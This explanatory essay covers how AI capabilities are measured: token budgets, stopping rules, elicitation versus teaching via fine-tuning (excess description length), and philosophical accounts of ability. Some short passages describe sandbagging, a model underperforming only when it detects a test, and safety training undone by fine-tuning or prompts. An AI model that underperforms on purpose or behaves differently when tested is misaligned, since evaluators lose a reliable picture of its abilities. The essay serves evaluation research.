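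AISI also found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. Tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has tested it only on hacking and software tasks. But it means that models run out of budget first on the longest tasks, which may be the ones that matter most in tests of dangerous abilities.

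Small budgets can also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models released over the previous year, AISI's estimated trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind much of this work, compared six models on tests of software engineering, mathematics and medicine. It warned that small budgets may miss more capability as models advance.

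More tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar difference within cybersecurity by calculating what completed runs would have scored with a lower spending limit. On Cybench, a set of offensive hacking tasks, success rose with spending. On the defensive benchmark BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 earned most of its points for less than 80 cents per task and gained little from further spending. Rescoring completed runs saves the expense of new runs, but it has the same weakness as Epoch's correction, since a model that had been told about the lower limit might have planned its work differently.

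### Measuring a gain in training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a hacking test may represent very different improvements. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. Take a model trained with an amount of computing C, add an enhancement such as a new tool, and measure the new score. Then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The gain is

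C′ / C

so a gain of 5 means that, on this test, the enhancement helped as much as training with five times the compute.

One of Davidson and colleagues' examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It did better than the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the fine-tuning improved Toolformer's results on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning took only about 0.1% of the compute used in Toolformer's original training.

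A gain that large could exceed the safety margins companies once used. If Anthropic's evaluators had missed one enhancement with a gain of 20 on the dangerous task, the company's old sixfold buffer would have been far too small. However, the gain applies to a particular task, so a calculator that helps with arithmetic may not help someone plan a cyberattack.

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate and warned that some enhancements help larger models more. AISI's later results suggest something similar for run-time compute. With twenty times as many tokens, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, while older models gained less. A gain measured on an old model therefore may not apply to a new one. C′ can also be impossible to calculate for the newest models, because there may be no larger model without the enhancement to compare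 them with.

### When to stop trying

An evaluator could stop at a fixed cap, when further effort brings little improvement, or when she has matched a threat actor's effort, but any of these rules can produce a misleading "cannot".

An evaluator who uses a fixed cap chooses a unit and a number before the test, runs every model until it succeeds or reaches the limit, and reports the scores. Epoch's $300 cap is one example. For a different collection of open problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a limit of one million output tokens per attempt and four attempts per problem. Setting the cap in advance makes models easier to compare and stops the evaluator from quitting as soon as she gets the answer she wants.

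A score measured under a token cap may have little to do with what the model could achieve. With 2.5 million tokens, a model will almost certainly fail a task that takes billions, however capable it is. AISI knows that its 2.5-million-token cap understates what models can do, but keeps it for time-horizon estimates because, without it, the best models succeed at too many tasks in its test suite for AISI to calculate a horizon. The cap is therefore useful for tracking progress, but failure under it is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

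An evaluator can raise the budget in steps, perhaps doubling it each time, and plot the scores. She stops when another step adds less than some small amount and reports the level reached. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" along these lines, by checking whether more compute still lets a model do harder tasks.

If each doubling of the budget adds five points, going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds five points, but going from 32 million to 33 million adds only about 0.2. An evaluator who adds a million tokens at a time will therefore think the score has stopped rising, even though going to 64 million would add another five points. A score can also stay at zero and then jump. In the simulated network attack, an evaluator who tried 5, 10 and 20 million tokens would have seen no completed attacks and might have stopped before reaching 30 million, where success became possible.

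The more serious problem is that a plateau applies only to one technique, and switching to another, such as fine-tuning, can start a new curve. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra gained 16 points when reasoning effort went from medium to high, then less than 5 points at each of the next two steps. An evaluator looking at those scores might reasonably have guessed that Astra would level off somewhere in the 60s. But the Provider Adapter harness started a new curve whose lowest point was 96.7%, which she could not have predicted from the first curve. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows under Project Naptime is an older example.

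An evaluator can sometimes see when to change technique. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, but past a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens helped less than the one before. Starting again and keeping the best result gave a constant improvement for each tenfold increase. So past some point it is better to spend the remaining tokens on fresh attempts than on extending one attempt. An evaluator who stopped when a single long attempt levelled off would miss this improvement. Even an evaluator who tried both techniques would not know what a third would do.

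Irregular suggests measuring *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It tends to fall as the budget grows, because more attempts get far enough to succeed, and then to rise as failing attempts waste money. The budget where it is lowest is a sensible choice for someone who wants results cheaply. The measure is less useful for deciding that a model cannot do a task, because it is undefined until the model succeeds at least once.

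To match a threat actor, the evaluator estimates the actor's money, time, skill and access to the model, and stops once she has put in at least that much effort. But the same budget can give the two of them very different chances of success. At AISI's average of $10 per run, an attacker with $10,000 can make 1,000 attempts on one target, while an evaluator who divides the same money among 100 tasks can make ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds once in 200 independent attempts, the attacker has a better than 99% chance of at least one success and the evaluator has about a 5% chance on any one task. The attacker has this advantage only if he can recognise a success and his failures don't alert the target.

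Threat actors can also copy techniques that other people discover. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits two outside users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, with first getting GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open FrontierMath problem. When Epoch reproduced their approach in its own scaffold, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved it at least some of the time. As techniques spread and tokens get cheaper, an attacker can do more with the same budget, so a verdict based on that budget should state when it was made.

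When testing for a dangerous ability, an evaluator who has matched the attacker's effort should check whether scores are still rising at that level. If they have plateaued, the evaluator should try at least one substantially different technique before concluding that the model has reached its limit. AISI recommends publishing the full curve of scores against compute, which would let readers who assume a different attacker find the scores for that attacker's budget.

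### What academic papers leave out

Most academic papers do not give readers enough information to do this. For their audit of academic evaluations, Gringras and Salahshoor searched a catalogue of papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested named language models on practical tasks. They had the full text of 4,766 of these papers and only the abstracts of the rest. They used a language model to extract the details and compared some of its judgments with those of human readers.

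Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) reported all the settings that applied to the model they tested, such as its reasoning mode, tools and scaffolding. About 72% described how they prompted the model. Among papers on models that could use tools, only 5.6% reported whether the model had access to them. Reporting has improved, but even in 2026 only 3% of papers gave all the applicable settings.

Many papers also tested models that were no longer the best available. The median paper's strongest model was 10.45 points behind the frontier on Epoch's index of general capability, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate when most of the tests took place, because only 18.4% of the full texts gave a date. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points.

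They expected papers with negative conclusions to use models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference. Missing details still weaken negative claims more, because a success shows that a model can do the task even if the paper doesn't describe the conditions. If a paper reports only that "AI" failed, readers do not know whether the researchers spent a month on elicitation or typed in one question.

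Such a paper may still be right, but a doctor or policymaker should not take its claim of inability as a statement about current AI without checking which model the researchers used and how they tested it. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that authors could report the most important details in about two sentences: the exact model version, the kind of ability the claim is about, and whether reasoning was on. For tests of AI agents, readers would also need the token or spending limit, the number of attempts, and a description of the scaffold.

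## When does fine-tuning bring out an ability, and when does it teach one?

Extra tokens and better scaffolds leave a model's parameters unchanged, so it is natural to credit the result to the model under test. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, and enough of it can teach a model almost anything.

A neural network with random parameters cannot complete a sentence, but training on trillions of words can turn it into GPT-4 or Claude. If "can" meant "can after any amount of further training", the random network could write software and pass medical exams. So could every other network large enough to learn those things, and evaluators could not tell these models apart. Evaluators who allow fine-tuning therefore need to limit it or work out how much of the final performance came from it.

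### Early attempts to draw the line

Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, wrote worse code when its prompt contained subtle bugs, even though it could do better. To say that Codex was performing below its ability, OpenAI's researchers had to define ability. In an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), they count a model as capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by prompting, by editing the network directly, or by fine-tuning on much less data than was used in *pre-training*, the long first stage of training on general text. A model is also capable of a task if it can do another task that requires it. For instance, a model that translates French novels well must be able to translate most of the words in them.

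"Much less" could still be a lot of data. If a developer pre-trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, a thousandth of that is 10 billion tokens, or roughly 100,000 books, and a model could learn a good deal from those. The appendix also says that the technique should harness latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities", but that is the distinction that needs defining. The conditions are also only sufficient, so an evaluator could use them to show that a model is capable of a task, but not that it is incapable.

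Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, set a similar condition on the amount of data but also looked inside the network. They define a model as having a capability if a linear calculation on one layer's activity gives the right answer for every input in a stated range. A model can therefore have an ability that never shows in its output. The range matters because an electronic circuit that adds 8-bit numbers can add, even though it fails on larger ones.

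They call a capability *relevant* to a new task if fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training can adapt it to give correct answers on the fine-tuning examples. It is strongly relevant if the answers are also correct on the rest of the task, and weakly relevant if they are not. Suppose the task is to judge whether a film review is favourable. A model that only looks for negative words may do well on the training examples, then misjudge a review that calls a film "definitely not bad". An evaluator who fine-tunes on 50 examples and tests on 50 very similar ones could miss this failure and report that the model can judge reviews when it is only using a shortcut.

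Jain and colleagues studied what fine-tuning changes in models whose abilities they already knew. They built some by compiling a program into a small network, and trained others on strings generated by artificial grammars. In one experiment, they took a network that could count one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the network could still count the original letter and add a constant.

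Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning often made a small addition to the model, which they call a *wrapper*, and left the old ability intact. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, could bring the old behaviour back. They found similar results in language models trained on simple children's stories, and concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities.

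Jain and colleagues studied fine-tuning with small datasets and small updates, mostly where the model had some relevant ability. Their results support the common assumption that a short fine-tuning run mostly redirects abilities the model already has, but are weaker evidence about long runs or tasks for which the model has little to build on. The researchers argue that a large pre-trained model is unlikely to lack relevant capabilities entirely. That may be true, but those capabilities can still fall well short of what the task requires. For example, a model that knows the vocabulary of organic chemistry may still be unable to plan a synthesis.

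### Checking what the training data supplied

Greenblatt and colleagues don't allow a French–English dictionary in the prompt, a rule that limits what the help contains rather than how much help is given. The same objection applies to fine-tuning on 50,000 French–English word pairs.

An evaluator can check whether fine-tuning taught a model vocabulary by testing it on words left out of the training data. If a model trains on 200 word pairs and then translates 5,000 other words, it must have learned those words earlier, because knowing that *chien* means dog doesn't help it translate *parapluie*. This check doesn't work for skills that follow rules. A thousand worked multiplications can teach a method that also works on other numbers, so success on new problems would show that the model can multiply after training, but not whether it could before.

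Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that very large fine-tuning runs can teach new capabilities, and they leave such runs out of their study. They also note that when several research groups used a little fine-tuning to undo a model's safety training, it wasn't always clear whether the fine-tuning brought out an ability that the safety training had hidden or put back one that the safety training had removed.

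### How small a change is enough?

An evaluator can limit how much fine-tuning teaches a model by limiting how many parameters it can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained only a few randomly chosen parameters and froze the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If the pre-trained model scored 20% and full fine-tuning raised that to 80%, these results would correspond to scores of up to 50% and about 77%.

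A hundred parameters of 16 bits each hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, which is about two sentences of plain text. A chemistry course would not fit in that space, so most of what the model does after fine-tuning must rest on what it learned before. The argument is weaker for 10,000 parameters, because they hold up to 20,000 bytes, or about 3,000 words, and a recipe can be much shorter than that.

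A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. This held across different tasks and model families, including reasoning models. The paper calls the method a "potential route" to separating elicitation from teaching. But a smooth curve has no obvious point where elicitation ends and teaching begins, so an evaluator would still need to know what the curve looks like for an ability the model certainly lacks.

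In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made many copies of a model and added random noise to each copy's parameters, without any ordinary training steps. They scored each altered copy on some examples of the task and let the best copies vote on the answers. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat standard training methods that used the same amount of computing. In one test, on an arithmetic puzzle, they tried 5,000 randomly altered copies.

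The noise contains nothing about the task, so information about the task can enter only through the choice of which copies to keep. Choosing one copy out of 5,000 takes about 12 bits. Choosing the best 50 takes about 400 bits, or 50 bytes, which is far too little to teach a model arithmetic from nothing. Gan and Isola caution that only part of the improvement came from better reasoning, and that part came from better formatting of the answers.

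### Excess description length

Counting parameters or random guesses gives only an upper limit on how much information went into the model. *Excess description length* (EDL) is meant to measure how much information the model absorbed and could use on new examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines it for supervised fine-tuning, in which each example has a question and a correct answer.

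The unit is the bit, and the starting point is the model's *loss*, a measure of how much the correct answer surprises it. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, the loss in bits is

−log₂ p

so an answer with a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/256 has a loss of 8 bits.

The evaluator goes through the examples one at a time. She records the model's loss on each example *before* training on it, then updates the model and moves on to the next. Call these losses ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on up to ℓₙ. She may then train on the same examples several more times. When she has finished, she measures the final model's average loss, L, on new examples from the same source. Then

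EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with a story about Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the model and the same questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one by one, in a code based on the model's predictions. The higher the probability the model gives an answer, the fewer bits it takes to send. After each answer, both of them train their copies on it in the same way. By the end, Bob has the same fine-tuned model as Alice, and she has sent him ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ bits.

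Some of those bits described details that the final model still can't predict, such as which of two equally good words the writer chose. The final model would need L bits for each new answer, or n × L for another set of the same size. Subtracting n × L leaves the information that improved the model's predictions on new examples.

The next table works through two invented cases.

| | Case A | Case B |
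|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 4 | 1,000 |
| Loss before each update | 8, 2, 1 and 1 bits | 6 bits on average |
| Total loss | 12 bits | 6,000 bits |
| Final loss on new examples | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Final loss × number of examples | 4 bits | 1,000 bits |
| EDL | 8 bits | 5,000 bits |

Both models end up equally good at predicting new answers. In case A, the model gave the first answer a low probability, but it gave the second a probability of 1/4, and by the third it predicted as well as it ever would. Training supplied only eight bits, enough to store one letter of the alphabet, so it can hardly have contained the skill. In case B, the model kept giving the answers low probabilities for much of the thousand examples, and training supplied 5,000 bits, 625 times as much. That looks more like teaching, although 5,000 bits is still only about a hundred words of plain text.

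A low EDL suggests a latent ability only if the model has also improved. If the loss is 6 bits on every training example and still 6 bits at the end, the EDL is zero because the model learned nothing useful, so it is not a sign of latent ability.

### How one example can settle which ability to use

A single example, or even 8 bits, can turn a model that fails into one that succeeds, because a pre-trained model can respond to the same text in many ways. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", it might reasonably answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One worked example shows which kind of answer the evaluator wants, and the model can use this on every later question.

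Suppose a model has eight equally likely ways of responding, and each gives a different answer to the first question. The correct answer has a probability of 1/8, so its loss is 3 bits. After the model is trained on that answer, only the way of responding that matches it remains. If that way also gives the correct answer to every later question, the loss falls to zero and the EDL is 3 bits. If the eight ways also give different answers to each later question, the training lowers the loss on each one by 3 bits. A small amount of information can therefore produce a large improvement, provided that one of the model's existing ways of responding is correct.

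A single yes-or-no answer can also carry many bits. Suppose there are 1,024 possible rules, and only the correct one gives "yes" to a particular question. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, that answer carries 10 bits and rules out every other rule. Donoway and colleagues state in one proposition that a yes-or-no example can add at most 1 bit to EDL. This holds on average if all 1,024 rules are equally likely to be correct, because "yes" would then be very rare. But an evaluator who knows the correct rule can choose the question that reveals it. A few well-chosen demonstrations may then be more informative than hundreds of random ones. This is a reason for evaluators to report how they selected the examples as well as how many they used.

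### Different patterns as the data grows

Donoway and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on datasets of different sizes and plotting EDL per example, rather than setting a number of bits at which elicitation becomes teaching. When fine-tuning elicits an ability, EDL per example should fall from the start. In case A, if the evaluator had stopped after one example, the final loss would have been about 2 bits and the EDL about 6. EDL per example would have been about 4 after two examples, and it was 2 after four. Further examples would add almost nothing to the total EDL.

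When fine-tuning teaches an ability, EDL per example may rise at first. Donoway and colleagues explain why with a simplified example. Suppose a skill consists of 100 equally common concepts, the model has learned none of them, and learning one reduces the loss by 5 bits whenever it comes up. After 10 random examples, the model has seen about 10 of the concepts. Those examples contained a lot of information it could not predict, but little of that information helps because the model still fails on most new examples. As it sees more of the concepts, each extra example reduces the final loss on a larger share of what it has already seen. Eventually most new examples repeat concepts it has learned.

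With K concepts, a saving of Δ bits for each and u = n/K, their model gives

EDL per example = (Δ/u) × (1 − (1 + u)e^(−u))

For the invented skill, that comes to about 0.2 bits per example with 10 examples, 1.5 bits with 179, and 0.5 bits with 1,000. The peak always falls at about 1.8 examples per concept. An evaluator who tried only 10 and 50 examples would see the figure rising but not know how far away the peak was.

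A task's format can mislead an evaluator. If every answer must begin with the same phrase, the model learns the phrase within a few examples, and EDL per example drops. The evaluator may mistake this drop for elicitation when the model has not yet learned anything about the task itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

An average can also hide an important ability. If only 1% of the test questions require a dangerous piece of knowledge, and learning it saves 5 bits on each of those, the average improvement is 0.05 bits per question. An evaluator interested in that knowledge should measure it on a separate set of questions.

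### Experiments on known and unknown skills

*Bits That Count* (2026), the companion paper with the main experiments, tested these ideas on several families of models, using tasks that included arithmetic, science questions and reading comprehension. It reports that a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance, while teaching a model to a similar level took orders of magnitude more information. The two patterns of EDL appeared in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

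The most useful experiment varied what the model knew beforehand. Donoway and colleagues report that they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, written with an operator sign, and then fine-tuned it on a related task. Fine-tuning showed the pattern of elicitation when the model had this earlier training and the pattern of teaching when it didn't, and the earlier training lowered the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100. Because the task was the same in both cases, a difference in difficulty can't explain the result, which makes this better evidence than comparing a task that a model probably knows with one that it probably doesn't.

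They also randomly shuffled the answers among the questions, and EDL fell almost to zero. However much computation a model uses to memorise shuffled answers, it won't predict new ones any better. If each answer is one of four equally likely letters, encoding it takes 2 bits before training, and encoding a new one still takes 2 bits afterwards. EDL therefore differs from a budget in money or training steps, because $100,000 of fine-tuning may supply 5,000 useful bits or none.

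Elicitation and teaching also differed in how much the model could learn when only a few parameters were trained. Many developers save money by freezing the model and training an *adapter*, a small set of added parameters. Adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter for elicitation, and at over 1 bit for teaching. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The two measures aren't identical, but the comparison suggests that parameters in the teaching runs held nearly as much as they could, while those in the elicitation runs held very little.

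By these thresholds, the invented case A, with 8 bits, would need an adapter of about 80 to 800 parameters, and the invented case B, with 5,000 bits, would need up to about 5,000 parameters. An evaluator who uses too small an adapter could report that the model cannot do a task when full fine-tuning would have succeeded. But Donoway and colleagues describe the thresholds as empirical observations and leave open why they have these values, so these estimates are only a rough guide for other models and tasks.

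### What EDL does not measure

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as on the model and the data. If the learning rate is too low, the model changes little after each example, so its loss stays high for longer and the EDL rises. With better settings, another evaluator could use the same model and examples and reach the same final loss with a much lower EDL. The first evaluator might then say that fine-tuning had taught the ability, and the second that it had elicited it. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a real difference in how efficiently the algorithms learn, and recommend keeping the algorithm fixed in any comparison. For a claim about the model, the lowest EDL that anyone has achieved would be the most informative figure, but finding it takes effort, so evaluators would still have to decide how much effort is enough.

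Donoway and colleagues analyze only supervised fine-tuning. Their theory does not yet cover reinforcement learning, which gives a model no correct answers to predict. This is a serious gap for evaluations of dangerous abilities. OpenAI used reinforcement learning when it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology, so nobody could calculate an EDL, as the theory defines it, for that part of the work.

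They also make no claim about whether a model knows or understands anything. EDL would be the same whether a model predicts answers better because it has grasped a principle or because it has found a statistical pattern. A shortcut that works throughout the test set therefore counts as learning, even if it would fail elsewhere. Jain and colleagues describe this difficulty with weakly relevant capabilities.

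The number of bits is also a poor guide to how hard it would be for an attacker to get the training data. Donoway and colleagues argue that the distinction matters for safety because people with few resources could bring out a latent ability, while teaching a new one requires more information. That is true if the information is equally hard to get in both cases. But an attacker can download 50,000 exam questions for free, whereas four good demonstrations of advanced virology may require a specialist he can't hire. He might find it easier to teach a model to answer the exam questions than to elicit a latent ability in virology.

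### Two kinds of learning or a continuum?

The experiments give some support to the view that elicitation and teaching differ in kind. EDL per example at first moves in opposite directions for the two, the adapter thresholds are far apart, and training on multiplication first turns one pattern into the other. If tasks differed only in how much data they need, we would expect curves of the same shape stretched over different lengths.

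However, the model with 100 concepts also suggests how fine-tuning could partly bring out an ability and partly teach it, because each concept is either known or unknown but a network can know any number of them. If a network already knows 90 of the concepts, only a tenth of the examples will teach it anything, so the peak in EDL per example falls from 1.5 bits to 0.15, and the total it can absorb falls from 500 bits to 50. If it knows half of them, the peak is half as high. When few concepts are missing, the bits the network needs to learn the format and the kind of answer wanted could hide the small peak completely.

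Gan and Isola's results also look continuous. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and measured how often a random change to the parameters improved the score by a given margin. This frequency rose steadily with model size. They describe two regimes, one in which good solutions are rare and one in which they are plentiful, but they did not find a size at which the first suddenly gave way to the second. Because they measured improvements in a score, their results don't show that the smaller models lacked the abilities altogether.

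The kind of pre-training material seems to matter as well as size. In a much simpler experiment, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves and then tested it on straight lines. Without pre-training, random changes to the network were useless. After pre-training on several kinds of curve, some of the changes gave good predictions. After pre-training on straight lines alone, the network was already so good that none of the changes improved it.

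The evidence so far fits a continuum from eliciting an ability to teaching one. The clearest results come from tasks near the ends, such as a skill that researchers had just taught the model or one that they had reason to think it lacked. Many tasks in a dangerous-capability evaluation probably involve some of both. For example, a model that can troubleshoot most of a laboratory protocol may need teaching only for two of the steps. Any cut-off between elicitation and teaching would then be a choice, much like the required score. *Task complexity*, which measures in bits the shortest program that reaches a given score, does not provide a natural boundary either.

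In the invented example at the start, a model scored 61% after fine-tuning on 50 examples and 85% after 50,000. The evaluator can report both scores, with the number of examples, the training method and the EDL of each run, without deciding whether the original model already had the ability behind the second score.

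## Can a model's ability be stated without choosing a budget?

An evaluator can accurately report that a model scores 61% after fine-tuning on 50 examples and 85% after 50,000. A company deciding on safeguards will still ask whether the model can do the task, and the answer depends partly on what "can" means. Suppose again that the pass mark is 50%, and that another evaluator reached 30% with tools and retries, stopped there, and reported that the model cannot do the task.

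On the *fact view*, the model either has the ability or lacks it, whether or not anybody finds out. The budget is just the effort put into looking for it. If the 50 examples brought out an ability that was already there, the evaluator who stopped at 30% was wrong, even if she worked carefully.

On the *relative view*, "the model can do this" is an incomplete claim, like "Leeds is north". Leeds is north of London and south of Edinburgh, and a model can do a task at one budget but not at another. The two evaluators chose different budgets, so they don't disagree.

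An evaluator who takes the *actor view* estimates what a particular person or group could get the model to do, as rules that name a threat actor require. A customer who can write prompts and build tools might reach 30%. A thief who has the weights and a specialist to write 50 demonstrations might reach 61%. The evaluator makes no claim about what is latent in the model, so it doesn't matter to her whether the model learned anything from the demonstrations.

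### Looking for an ability that is already there

Researchers often talk as if the fact view were true. Greenblatt and colleagues write that prompting does not reliably get the best performance from a model "even if the capability is present". They mention earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. It would be odd to say that those models lost an ability while talking to such users and regained it afterward.

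Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with children, who may fail a test because they can't follow the instructions. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in language models. They tested analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgments of grammar, using more and less demanding methods. The more demanding methods gave lower scores, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. An evaluator who gives a small and a large model the same demanding test may therefore exaggerate the difference in their underlying abilities.

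On the fact view, an evaluator who reports "cannot" needs reason to think her search would have found the ability if it existed. Fine-tuning can miss an ability for ordinary reasons. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a model that does a task better with its own inhuman strategy than by imitating people. Fine-tuning that model on human demonstrations could make it look less capable than it is.

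She also needs a reason to think that a success didn't come from the training. EDL may help, since Donoway and colleagues expect it to be small relative to the improvement when fine-tuning elicits an ability. The fact view implies that there is a right answer to whether the 50,000 examples taught the ability. But if there is no sharp line between elicitation and teaching, as the evidence so far suggests, there may be no right answer for many of the tasks evaluators care about.

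### A definition based on trying

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* proposes a definition that doesn't mention a budget. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This adapts the *conditional analysis*, a long-standing theory of human ability which holds that a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried.

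Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He could get one vase right by luck, so having the ability requires getting them right reliably. He could have the ability and still fail in a badly lit room. He could also sort a whole collection correctly without having the ability, if he sorted by condition and the forgeries happened to be in worse condition. Harding and Sharadin think that most machine learning researchers implicitly use a simpler definition, in which a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. That definition accounts for the bad lighting but not the coincidence, so they add the requirement that the model be trying to do the task.

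They say a model tries to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding, and they don't assume that the model has intentions. An evaluator can test this by changing the question. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" because it is adding, its answer should change when she replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when she asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to answer 57 to everything would get the original question right, but its answer wouldn't change with the numbers. She throws out the answers that fail this test and checks how often the rest are correct.

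This is a sensible way to treat refusals. The 0.0 that gpt-oss scored by declining biology questions would not count against the model, because it made no attempts. But if a model declines every question, the evaluator has no attempts to score and would need a helpful-only version of the model or a prompt that gets past the refusals. Harding and Sharadin also warn against drawing conclusions about a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions.

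Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to deal with. A model might work out each sum correctly and then give a number one too high. Its answers would change with the numbers but not with the wording, so they would pass the test as attempts at addition, and an evaluator would conclude that the model tries to add and can't. Harding and Sharadin present the test as one way to apply their definition, and say that researchers may also have to look inside the model. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the evaluator has few irrelevant changes to try.

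### What counts as the same model

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its architecture and parameters. They treat prompts, sampling settings and most scaffolding as conditions in which it operates. An evaluator may choose the conditions that suit each model best, even if each needs a different prompt. Solved examples in a prompt can get the model to attempt the right task, while a request for step-by-step reasoning makes its attempts more likely to succeed.

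In the invented example, the scores of 4% and 30% therefore come from one model under two sets of conditions, and the 30% is better evidence of what it can do. Harding and Sharadin would make an exception for very complex scaffolding, which they would count as a change to the architecture, and so as a new model. They think where to draw this line is largely a matter of convention.

A helpful prompt may contain the ability itself, as Greenblatt and colleagues' French–English dictionary does. The requirement to try rules out some of these prompts, but an evaluator has to apply it carefully. A model that looks up each word will seem to be translating, because its answer changes when the French word changes and stays the same when the evaluator rephrases the request. The evaluator could test whether it knows French by altering the dictionary so that *chien* means "cat". If the model then answers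 "cat", looking words up explains its answers better than knowing French does.

On this definition, fine-tuning always produces a new model because it changes the parameters. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. Strictly speaking, then, the 61% and the 85% are scores of two other models. They accept that if a model needs very little computing to learn a task, relative to its original training, this is indirect evidence that it could already do the task. They also suggest that the computing required might be a natural measure of how hard the ability is to elicit. But they don't set a threshold for "very little", so an evaluator who wants to use the 61% as evidence about the original model still has to choose a budget.

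### Models that cannot try

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes several problems with the conditional analysis, including one from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. He imagined being unable to touch red sweets, perhaps because they reminded him of drops of blood. The analysis implies that he can take one, because he would if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to make that choice.

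Safety training could put a model in the same position. Harding and Sharadin think that training on human preferences, a standard way of making chatbots helpful and harmless, mostly changes what a model tries to do. A chatbot that refuses to write hate speech can usually still write it, as the right prompt or a little fine-tuning shows. But if the training worked perfectly and no prompt could ever get the model to try, it seems natural to say that the model can no longer write hate speech, even if an attempt would succeed.

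Trying to do something can also prevent a person from doing it. Harding and Sharadin mention a dancer who becomes so nervous when she tries to dance that she only flails about. Philosophers imagine a similar case with an object, a crystal glass that is fragile but wouldn't break if struck, because it would turn to steel just before anything hit it. A model that did badly only when a question looked like a test would be comparable, since an evaluator's attempt to observe the ability would make it disappear.

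To deal with such cases, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and his colleagues changed the analysis in 2017. On their version, a person can do something if some action is available to her and, if she tried that action, she would do the thing. The dancer might manage by concentrating on the music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves unexplained why an action is available to one person and not to another. For language models, Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce it.

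Availability is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no verdict needs a cut-off. If a model attempts a forbidden task in one reply out of a million, someone who collects 1,000 replies has about a 0.1% chance of seeing an attempt, while someone who collects ten million can expect to see about ten. Whether the action counts as available therefore depends on how many replies we are prepared to collect, and that number is an elicitation budget.

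Other conditions can *mask* an ability without removing it. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if struck. Harding and Sharadin treat a content filter as a similar mask. If a filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its general ability to produce them but couldn't exercise it in that deployment. A company could truthfully say that its chatbot cannot write malware even though the underlying model can. Customers would care about what the chatbot can do, but someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter.

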